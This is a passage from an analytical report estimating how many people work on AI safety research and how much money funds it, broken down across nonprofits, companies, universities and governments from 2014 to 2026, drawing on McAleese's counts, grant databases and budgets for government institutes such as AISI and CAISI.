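The two counts measure different things. Glass.ai included work on security and on keeping chatbots from harming users' mental health, much of which falls outside the narrow definition. It also included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and people who report security flaws for a reward. But a search of public profiles misses anyone who doesn't describe their work online. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said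 that its safety work was "not siloed into one function" and that 119 was far below the number of people whose main job was reducing risks from advanced AI.

Some of the gap also comes from the figures' different dates. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to its registration statement for a stock-market listing, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). With the company growing that fast, any figure for its safety staff soon goes out of date, and McAleese's is from September 2025.

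If about half of the 373 people Glass.ai counted do research that fits the narrow definition, companies match the nonprofits' 259 FTEs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the proportion is above or below half.

Universities are probably undercounted too. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told McAleese that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10, and that many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation. The many papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker with no link to a listed organisation support this last point, since a good number presumably come from professors and doctoral students whom McAleese's list would also miss. The Berkeley researcher also pointed out that Chinese groups were missing. The only Chinese organisation among the 66 active ones is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University.

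The table below shows how much the technical split changes under different assumptions. Each row makes only the change listed and keeps the rest of McAleese's figures.

| Assumption | Nonprofits | Companies | Universities | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figures | 43% | 27% | 22% | 8% |
| No staff from MATS, Constellation or the London Initiative | 38% | 29% | 24% | 9% |
| Twice as many company staff | 34% | 43% | 17% | 7% |
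| Twice as many university staff | 35% | 22% | 36% | 7% |
| Twice as many of both | 29% | 36% | 29% | 6% |
| Glass.ai's 373 in place of McAleese's 85 for the leading developers | 29% | 51% | 15% | 6% |

Companies, universities or nonprofits can come first, depending on which correction one accepts. Doubling the university count puts universities only three FTEs ahead of nonprofits, which is effectively a tie. Governments stay below 10% in every row and would need about five times as many staff to match the nonprofits.

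### Policy, governance and campaigning

McAleese estimates that the non-technical field has 500 FTEs in 49 organisations, though his published table lists 489 FTEs in 45. The table below sorts those 489 using the same rules as the technical list.

| Sector | Organisations | FTEs | Share | Largest members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 34 | 316 | 65% | Centre for the Governance of AI 40, Epoch AI 20, Pause AI 20 |
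| Governments | 5 | 100 | 20% | European AI Office 50, UK AI Security Institute 25 |
| Universities | 4 | 53 | 11% | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25, Center for Security and Emerging Technology 20 |
| Companies | 2 | 20 | 4% | OpenAI 10, Google DeepMind 10 |

The governments' figure includes two Chinese bodies with 15 FTEs, the China AI Safety and Development Association and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Their relationship to the state is hard to judge from outside. Counting them as nonprofits would lower the governments' share to 17%.

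The companies' 4% share is too low because the table leaves out Anthropic, xAI and Meta. A reader objected that McAleese should include either all the leading developers or none, and he agreed to add more. His total is 11 FTEs higher than the sum of his table, possibly because of this change. If all 11 belong to companies, their share rises to 6%.

Most of these people are not researchers. McAleese labels each organisation by its main activity, and those labelled "research" have 161 of the 489 FTEs. Governance organisations have 223, including the staff of the European AI Office, who help enforce the European Union's AI law. Advocacy groups have 79, including the staff of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. The total of 1,100 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many people work on AI safety in some way, but it is too high as a count of safety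 researchers at the organisations listed.

Even the research organisations often study other subjects too. A member of the Leverhulme Centre, at the University of Cambridge, estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, and the rest covered ethics and the humanities. McAleese said he had tried to count only the relevant fraction of each organisation's staff but might have set it too high in some cases. His standard had also loosened. After a similar objection in 2022, he cut his count for the Leverhulme Centre to about four people, but in 2025 he counted 25.

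This makes the growth in non-technical work, from 100 to 500 people in three years, look faster than it was. The field did expand, as governments opened new institutes and campaigning groups appeared. McAleese also found that the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300, although anyone can add the label to their profile.

### How fast the technical field has grown

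*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates growth by fitting curves to the numbers of technical organisations and FTEs from 2010 to 2025. The curves rise by 24% a year for organisations and 21% a year for FTEs. For the non-technical field, McAleese fitted a straight line and gives the growth rate as about 30%, but a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth rate falls over time.

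The technical rate has a more serious problem. McAleese did not have past staff numbers, so he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. His estimate for 2015 is about 50 people. A reader who was in the field that year thought that at most 30 people in the world were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his estimate was too high.

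This rule treats each organisation's size as constant, so the estimated total rises only when someone founds a new one. Adding up the organisations that existed in 2022 gives 386 FTEs for that year, well above the 300 that McAleese counted at the time. His earlier post instead assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew in a straight line to its current size. Applying that rule to the new list gives only about 158 FTEs for 2022, because under it Anthropic, founded a year earlier, would have had few staff.

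| Estimate for 2022 | Technical FTEs in 2022 | Annual growth to 604 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff constant since founding | 386 | 16% |
| McAleese's count at the time | 300 | 26% |
| Staff growing in a straight line from one | 158 | 56% |

The middle row is the most credible because it compares two actual counts, though their categories differ slightly. The 2022 count included about 80 people under "other", such as independent researchers and academics outside the listed groups. The 2025 table has no such category, so growth within organisations may have been faster than 26%.

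One reader compared McAleese's 21% with the growth of research on AI capabilities, which he estimated at 30–40% a year, and concluded that safety was falling behind. Estimates of safety's growth range from 16% to 56%, so the comparison can't show whether he is right.

Another reader noticed that the new series was higher than the old one in every past year. For 2016, McAleese had put the technical field at under 50 people in his first post and over 100 in his second. The reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had been working on safety for years. If that happened again, the true total would be 50–100% higher than the current figure, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time but had also changed the rule for past years.

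The change of rule can account for the whole revision to the 2016 figure. The new list gives 108 FTEs for that year under the new rule, which assumes that staff numbers never change, but only about 34 under the old rule, which is consistent with McAleese's first estimate. The upward revisions are therefore poor evidence of an undercount. Specific corrections from people who know the organisations are better evidence, and they suggest an undercount at companies and universities more than at the nonprofits that McAleese's list covers best.

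His old model had also predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, a fifth below the 604 he counted. That gap, too, could come from faster growth, a longer list or both.

The founding dates do show where new organisations have appeared. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 have 243 FTEs, with 131 in nonprofits, 58 in companies, 51 in governments and three in universities. The university figure is low mostly because of the method. A professor who turns to safety research doesn't found an organisation, and an established group that takes on ten more students is counted as if it had always had them. Hiring at Anthropic and DeepMind since 2023 doesn't appear as growth for the same reason.

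### People entering the field in 2026

No full successor to McAleese's count has appeared, but there are some signs that it is going out of date quickly. LinkedIn said in 2026 that hiring demand for AI safety jobs had risen by 91% in a year, the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported. LinkedIn's category includes policy work and people who build safeguards into products as well as researchers, and the figure measures demand for staff rather than the number employed.

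Training programmes may have changed the total more. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year. If each fellowship lasted three months full time, they would add up to 500–625 FTEs, about as many as McAleese counted in all technical research in 2025. The real figure is probably lower, since some programmes are short or remote. It's unclear how many fellows stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, but it is among the most selective programmes and may place its fellows more easily than other programmes do.

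How the fellows are counted could also change the split by sector. Nonprofits run many of the programmes, and counting all 500–625 FTEs as theirs would raise their share of technical research to about 70%. Counting the fellows where they work would instead put many of them in universities and companies.

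## Adding up the grants: from under $2 million in 2014 to over $100 million in 2024

Many of the nonprofits in McAleese's staff count depend on grants, and the larger donors publish lists of what they give. Several people have used these lists to estimate global spending on AI safety. Their totals are more useful for learning who funds the research than who does it.

### Estimates for 2014 to 2019

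Sebastian Farquhar produced the earliest tally, which appears in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster) from AI far more capable than people. If only part of an organisation's work met this description, he estimated the share from its list of projects. For companies, he talked to researchers about how much time went on safety, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing.

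Farquhar's total for 2014 is $1.75 million, split roughly evenly between the Future of Humanity Institute, at the University of Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. Companies had almost no part in the field. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. By then, more than 50 organisations had safety programmes. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

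Farquhar thought that at the end of 2016 Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. If the second figure applies to each company, the three had four to seven researchers in total. At his rate they would cost $1.2–2.1 million a year, or 11–20% of his forecast for 2017. He warned that such figures could exaggerate the growth of the field, because several of these researchers had moved from nonprofits or universities, and a move to OpenAI could raise a researcher's cost about tenfold without a similar effect on the work.

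Benjamin Todd made the next estimate, for 2019, in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), published by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Using the grants database of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, Todd estimated that AI safety received about $40 million. He put this at about 10% of the movement's funding, the same share as biosecurity and far below the 44% for global health. He called his figures extremely rough.

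Some of the jump from $6.6 million to $40 million in three years probably comes from a change in method. Farquhar counted money when an organisation spent it, while a grants database records it when the funder awards it. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, three times the total spending Farquhar counted for that year. The institute passed money on to researchers, and Farquhar assumed that they spent none of it in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

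Large grants can also be hard to classify. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, pay for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they put $30 million into OpenAI's nonprofit through their foundation in 2017, nearly three times what Farquhar expected the whole field to spend that year. OpenAI was building AI systems as well as studying their safety, so anyone adding up grants has to decide how much of the $30 million to count as safety funding.

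### How McAleese built the 2024 tally

McAleese updated *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* in January 2025 to include 2024 grants. He started with the grant records of the main funders. Besides Open Philanthropy, these include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. For funders without a full database, he relied on announcements.

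He then picked out the safety grants, using the narrow definition and leaving out work on fairness, privacy and jobs. For 2024 he counted $13.2 million of the $19.9 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave, and $4 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's $5.4 million. A few decisions about large grants can change the total a lot. Open Philanthropy's median safety grant is about $257,000, but the average is $1.67 million. Large grants also make single-year totals unreliable, because a grant for several years of work counts entirely in the first. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million to spend over five years.

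Finally, McAleese avoided double-counting money that one funder had passed to another. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, and the fund made grants of $6.7 million that year, about two-thirds of them for AI safety. Some of that money would appear in both funders' totals, so he subtracted the payment from Open Philanthropy's. This credits the fund with money that came from Open Philanthropy, but it doesn't change the split by sector because both are philanthropic.

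He mentions no similar correction for other payments between funders, so some double counting may remain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given to the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Future of Life Institute has contributed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds.

The table below puts his figures for 2024 into three groups.

| Source | Grants in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Philanthropy** | **$88.3 million** | **79%** |
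| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million | |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0 million | |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0 million | |
| Manifund, a crowdfunding site | $1.5 million | |
| Other | $1.0 million | |
| **Schemes announced by companies** | **$12.9 million** | **12%** |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million | |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | $3.0 million | |
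| **US National Science Foundation** | **$10.0 million** | **9%** |
| **Total** | **$111.2 million** | **100%** |

The table covers only grants. It leaves out what companies pay their own safety staff and what most public bodies spend, including the government institutes that test AI models. The 79% is therefore philanthropy's share of the grants McAleese could find, and its share of all spending on safety research must be much lower.

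The name on a scheme in the table doesn't always identify who paid. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes two payments that OpenAI's nonprofit made in 2024: a superalignment grant of $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, and $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, apparently the industry body's fund. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned to spend over two years. If half of that $5 million fell in 2024 and McAleese's figures include all three payments, crediting them to philanthropy would raise its share to 83%, leaving 10% for companies and 7% for government.

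### Why one projection for 2024 was $189 million

Before the 2024 data were available, a reader of McAleese's post compiled a table totaling $189 million. It included some spending that McAleese left out, and several of the amounts were guesses.

| Item (millions of dollars) | Reader's projection | McAleese's tally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' spending on their own safety work | 30 | not counted | −30 |
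| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 | −25 |
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | 20 | not counted | −20 |
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 | −16.4 |
| Jaan Tallinn, or the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20 | 13.2 | −6.8 |
| Company grant schemes | not counted | 12.9 | +12.9 |
| National Science Foundation | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Smaller donors | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| **Total** | **189** | **111.2** | **−77.8** |

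Companies' internal spending and the British taskforce account for $50 million of the gap. McAleese's tally leaves both out because neither is a grant from a fund. The taskforce figure was a guess, because the government had announced £100 million without making clear how many years it would cover.

The Future of Life Institute accounts for another $25 million of the difference. McAleese counted $5 million in grants from the institute, a figure he called uncertain, and included only the grant programmes it had announced. He left out the cryptocurrency worth $665 million that it received in 2021. The reader supposed that the institute might get $300 million from selling the cryptocurrency and spend the money over ten years, or $30 million a year, but doubted that it would spend that much in 2024.

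The projection for Open Philanthropy was extrapolated from earlier years. Part of the difference between the reader's figures and McAleese's may come from how each handled money passed between funds. The reader counted only the part of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that came from elsewhere, while McAleese subtracted the shared money from Open Philanthropy's total. Either method works, but someone who took one figure from each table would count the money twice or miss it.

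In the other direction, the reader had left out the company grant schemes, which account for $12.9 million of McAleese's tally.

The split by sector depends much more on what is included than on errors in the amounts. Adding the reader's $30 million for companies and $20 million for the taskforce to McAleese's tally gives $161 million. Philanthropy's share then falls from 79% to 55%, while the companies' share rises from 12% to 27% and government's from 9% to 19%.

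### Coefficient Giving's own figures

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (growing the field, for example by training people) in 2024. McAleese had found $63.6 million for the same year.

Coefficient Giving probably reports a higher figure because it counts money when it commits it, includes security and fieldbuilding, and knows about grants that it had not published by January 2025. Its figure may include some work that McAleese would have excluded. But if it is the better estimate, the 2024 total was about $216 million, nearly twice McAleese's estimate, and philanthropy supplied 89% of it.

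The change of source also affects the calculated growth rate. Coefficient Giving's commitments slightly more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Comparing the $351 million with McAleese's $63.6 million would make the increase look more than fivefold in a single year.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, as much as in all of 2025. Its largest safety grant ever is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant exceeds McAleese's total for all funders combined in 2024. AI safety has also become a larger share of the foundation's giving. McAleese estimated that it accounted for about 12% of what Open Philanthropy had given since 2017, compared with about a third of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving reportedly gave in 2025.

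Much of the money committed in 2026 will pay for work in later years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its research on AI control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is to receive $68 million over three. Counting both grants in full in 2026 adds more than $138 million to that year's total, although they pay for about $58 million of work a year.

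### Other donors in 2025 and 2026

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for prospective grant applicants and donors, lists the main donors' giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. The table below uses its figures, except that Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is the foundation's own. The bulletin's figure for that year is $400 million, based on the public grants of two of the foundation's funds. Those funds probably also pay for work that the foundation doesn't count in its own, smaller figure.

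| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors coordinate grants | none | $20 million |
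| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| **Total** | **$492 million** | **$1,776 million** |

Some of the 2026 figures are weak. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and its $350 million comes from doubling what it directed in the first half of the year. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post about one of its funds, describes grants for nuclear risk as well as AI. Macroscopic's $100 million comes from a job advertisement, and Macroscopic also funds other causes, including animal welfare. The $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the middle of the $20–40 million range for its 2026 round given in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* by Shapira (2026), who is one of the people recommending grants in that round.

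The bulletin also warns that some money may appear in more than one row. Adding recipients' announcements would increase this double counting. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained the money in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all three of which are already in the table.

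As far as public announcements show, company grant programmes have not grown nearly as fast. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to a British government fund for alignment research, about a fifth of the £27 million available (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). A tally based on the fund's name would count OpenAI's money as government funding. In August the AI company Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service, not in cash (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

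If company schemes and the National Science Foundation had together given $22.9 million in 2025, as they did in 2024, philanthropy would have supplied about 96% of that year's grants. They would have had to give about $128 million to keep their combined share at 21%. If they gave $22.9 million again in 2026 and the bulletin's expectations for that year were met, philanthropy would supply 99%.

### Whether the OpenAI Foundation's money counts

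The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the largest new donor that makes its own grants. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, according to Observer. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" without setting a timetable. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the next year, compared with the $7.6 million it granted in 2024 (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026).

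Most of the money the OpenAI Foundation has announced so far is not for safety research. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* lists $100 million for fighting Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on the economic effects of AI. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports $50 million in grants to 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) reports that the resilience programme began with grants of over $130 million. That is about a quarter of the $530 million in these four announcements.

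*Resilience in the age of AI*, by the resilience programme's head, Zaremba, lists four areas of work: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The OpenAI Foundation describes the model safety part as independent testing, better industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems. That part fits the narrow definition, but the work on young people does not, and much of the biological work concerns diseases of any origin. The bulletin's $250 million for 2026 seems to cover all four areas. Divided equally, it would provide about $63 million for model safety, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to all its causes.

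The split between sectors depends more on how the foundation is classified than on the exact amount. Under the OECD's rules it is a nonprofit, even though it controls a company and most of its wealth is shares in that company. Counting its $250 million as company money would raise the companies' share of the 2026 grants from under 1% to about 15%.

Other philanthropic money also comes from AI companies. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, and Shapira calls him one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle and plan to give away any large gain. More may follow when Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expects some of the people who can then sell shares to become donors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is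 waiting on the AI IPOs*, also links the next increase in safety funding to those listings. Coefficient Giving is already making larger grants, partly to prepare organisations for the new money, though it says nobody knows how much will arrive or when.

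## Public money: government institutes and research programmes

Government money is harder to add up than philanthropic money, because much of it pays for the staff of public institutes and does not appear in lists of grants. Among these institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the clearest official figures. Besides doing research, both test advanced AI models and advise their governments.

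### From an announcement to a year's research

Governments usually announce a single sum for several years. Anyone comparing it with a company's or foundation's annual spending has to divide it by the number of years, which the announcement may not give, and subtract the cost of staff who write policy or run routine tests. They also have to assign any money that a government institute passes on to universities to only one sector, so that it isn't counted twice.

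The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023. The table below uses that figure to estimate one year's research.

| Step | Assumption | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Announced total | | £100 million |
| Divide by the number of years | Two financial years, to March 2025 | £50 million |
| Take out grants to others | £5 million a year | £45 million |
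| Take out policy staff | One in three | £30 million |
| Take out routine testing | Half of technical staff's time | £15 million |

The estimate depends most on how many years the taskforce's budget is spread over. The reader who put the taskforce at $20 million for 2024 was in effect assuming more than six. Two years, or £50 million a year, is more plausible because the AI Security Institute has since reported funding of £66 million per financial year.

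The grants figure is based on the assumption that the institute spreads the "over £15 million" on its website across three years. The staff split comes from McAleese's 2025 headcount of 50 technical and 25 non-technical people at the institute. IFP, an American think tank, puts the ratio of technical to support staff at comparable organisations, including AISI, at between 6:1 and 10:1, which suggests a smaller deduction.

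The share of its time that AISI spends on testing is a guess. Designing a new test for dangerous abilities counts as safety research even under the narrow definition, while running an established test on each new model mostly produces information for ministers and developers. AISI does both and doesn't separate them in its public figures.

The £100 million therefore amounts to £15–30 million a year of research inside the institute, plus £5 million of grants. Counting the grants by funder gives government a total of £20–35 million, while counting them by who does the research assigns most of the £5 million to universities.

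### Britain's current budget

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report, DSIT (2026) describes £240 million of "continued investment" in AISI over the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That is £60 million a year, which is also the 2026–27 figure in DSIT's budget memorandum to Parliament (DSIT, 2026). It is a cut of £9 million, or 13%, from the final budget for 2025–26.

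The £66 million figure on AISI's website probably dates from before the cut. The same page still lists Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist, but he now leads Resolution, the new alignment organisation.

DSIT classes the £60 million as research and development under the OECD's definition. AISI's whole budget was recently about that size, so the department seems to count nearly everything the institute does as research, including its tests and perhaps some of its policy work. Even an official research figure can therefore need the correction for staff.

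Actual spending can also differ from plans, and DSIT doesn't treat the research figures in its memorandum as firm commitments. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another public funder, had a final research budget of about £184 million for 2025–26 but appears to have spent £152 million.

AISI's budget understates its resources because AISI also has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. Other researchers use these computers too, and there is no published figure for how much of the computing time goes to safety research.

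According to DSIT's annual report from July 2026, the institute has over 100 technical staff, twice as many as McAleese counted in September 2025. Replacing his count with 100 would raise governments' share of technical staff in his table from 8% to 15%.

In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the spending. The money would add £40 million a year if spread over the three financial years from 2027–28, raising the budget to £100 million a year, or £30 million a year if spread over four.

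The same package contains £295 million for other work labelled AI security, most of which is not AI safety research. The largest part is a £165 million biosecurity initiative, which includes a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The OECD's method would exclude these credits.

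A further £130 million is for using AI to defend computer networks and find weaknesses in them. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Responding to incidents is not research, though some of the unit's findings could be useful to researchers.

### The American institute

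CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it and shifted its focus to national security risks and foreign AI.

NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI: encouraging the use of AI in the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment clearly overlaps with safety research, though testing Chinese models can also involve looking for dangerous abilities. The staff count therefore probably needs a larger correction for CAISI than for AISI.

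For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, the statement accompanying the spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement and up to $10 million for CAISI. Members of Congress who asked for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) treated the $10 million as part of the $55 million, so adding the two to get $65 million would count CAISI twice.

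IFP estimates CAISI's budget at about $15 million, because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to spend over two years. The $15 million is about a fifth of AISI's £60 million ($78 million at $1.30 to the pound).

IFP's cost estimates also give a rough way to separate research from other work. IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and divided $52 million of the cost into four groups.

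| Work | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 47% |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million | 26% |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 20% |
| Bringing technical experts into government | $3.5 million | 7% |

If CAISI divides its present budget in the same way, research takes 54% of it, counting the work on tests and on recruiting experts as research. Including the running of tests raises the share to 80%. With a budget of $10–15 million, research would receive $5–12 million a year. Even the lower figure may be too high, since some of the work on standards is not research.

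The same model gives a rough size for CAISI. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and adds 10% for other costs and then 18% for contracts and computing. At those rates, $15 million would pay for about 33 people, 28 to 30 of them technical staff. This is a Fermi estimate, made by multiplying a few guessed quantities, but it suggests that CAISI has less than a third as many technical staff as AISI.

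Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, reported that the administration had asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. IFP puts the request at $27 million. The administration also wanted to cut NIST's overall laboratory funding by 14%. In June the House and Senate were still working on their own versions of the budget.

IFP thinks the increase would pay for only a basic version of the centre, which it prices at $26 million. It puts the cost of doing everything in the AI Action Plan at $84 million, including support staff, contracts and computing. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, and its estimate assumes that the government should do all this work itself or pay for it through CAISI.

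### Grants with several funders

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the academic research in the United States, planned to spend $20 million on its AI safety programme over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

Classifying the money by the name of the programme puts all $20 million under government, while classifying it by source puts $15 million under government and $5 million under philanthropy. If the recipients are all universities, classifying it by who does the research puts the whole sum under universities. Adding the programme's $20 million to Open Philanthropy's own list of grants counts the $5 million twice, so the money appears to total $25 million.

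Counting awards by the year they are made can also misstate annual spending. Suppose the foundation awarded $10 million in each of 2023 and 2024, and every award lasted three years. Researchers would then spend about $3.3 million in 2023, $6.7 million in 2024, $6.7 million in 2025 and $3.3 million in 2026. McAleese's tally gives the programme $10 million for 2024, which is right for new awards but 50% more than researchers would spend that year. The public share of spending would be $5 million in 2024 and $2.5 million in 2026.

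AISI runs the main British schemes. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes the institute's Challenge Fund, which it launched in 2025 with £5 million and a limit of £200,000 per project. The money can support at least 25 projects on subjects such as preventing misuse and keeping autonomous systems under human oversight.

The Alignment Project is larger and has more funders. Irving, quoted by Greenberg of the technology news site Digit, said that it brought together governments, industry, philanthropists, venture capitalists and researchers, and offered computing as well as money. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of the £27 million available from this British fund, so the British government supplied at most £21.4 million, and probably less, because there are other partners.

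AISI's website describes the institute as "mobilizing" £15 million in grants, which could include other funders' money. Some or all of the £15 million may also be an earlier total for the Alignment Project. Adding the £15 million, £5 million and £27 million would probably count some grants twice, and would credit the government with money from companies.

Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has a much larger AI budget, but little of it is for safety. *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts the budget at £1.6 billion over four years, or £400 million a year. UKRI's AI strategy includes explainable AI and systems with a human in the loop, which fit the broad definition, as well as sustainable AI and computing on local devices, which mostly don't. In ETO's count, safety made up 3.2% of British AI articles. If UKRI spent the same share of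 its AI budget on safety, that would be about £13 million a year. Some of this could overlap with AISI's grants, because the £1.6 billion includes work that UKRI carries out for DSIT.

### Yearly spending by government

The table below applies the corrections to the latest budgets. The British figures rest on two assumptions: AISI gives £5 million a year in grants, and between two-thirds and ten-elevenths of the rest of its budget pays for technical staff. The lower figure also excludes half of the technical staff's time as routine testing. Doubling the assumed grants would raise the lower figure by only about £3 million. The upper US figure includes $2.5 million for the NSF programme.

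The upper limits for the broad definition also include £13 million from UKRI in Britain and all of NIST's AI research and measurement in the United States. The US upper limit leaves out NSF's other AI grants, so it is probably too low.

The European Union and China are missing because McAleese's headcount lists staff but not spending, which makes it a poor basis for a range. The 50 people he counts at the European AI Office are mostly not researchers, and his figure of 15 for two Chinese bodies doesn't cover grants to Chinese universities and state laboratories. Those universities and laboratories do a lot of research under the broad definition (ETO counts 494 articles from the Chinese Academy of Sciences), and public money presumably pays for much of it. Canada, Japan and Singapore also have safety institutes, so worldwide public spending is higher than the two rows show.

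Under the narrow definition, the two governments together spend about $35–87 million a year, or between a tenth and a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

| Government | Year | Institute's budget | Research, narrow definition | Upper limit, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2026–27 | £60 million | £23–55 million ($30–72 million) | £68 million ($88 million) |
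| United States | Fiscal year 2026 | $10–15 million | $5–15 million | $63 million |

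## Companies and universities, which publish no safety budget

Grant lists and government budgets leave out what companies spend on their own safety teams and what universities spend on safety research from general funds. Neither sector publishes these sums, so estimates start from the number of people and the cost per person.

### McAleese's formula for companies

McAleese made such an estimate for companies in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. His formula is:

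yearly spending = safety staff × average salary × 2

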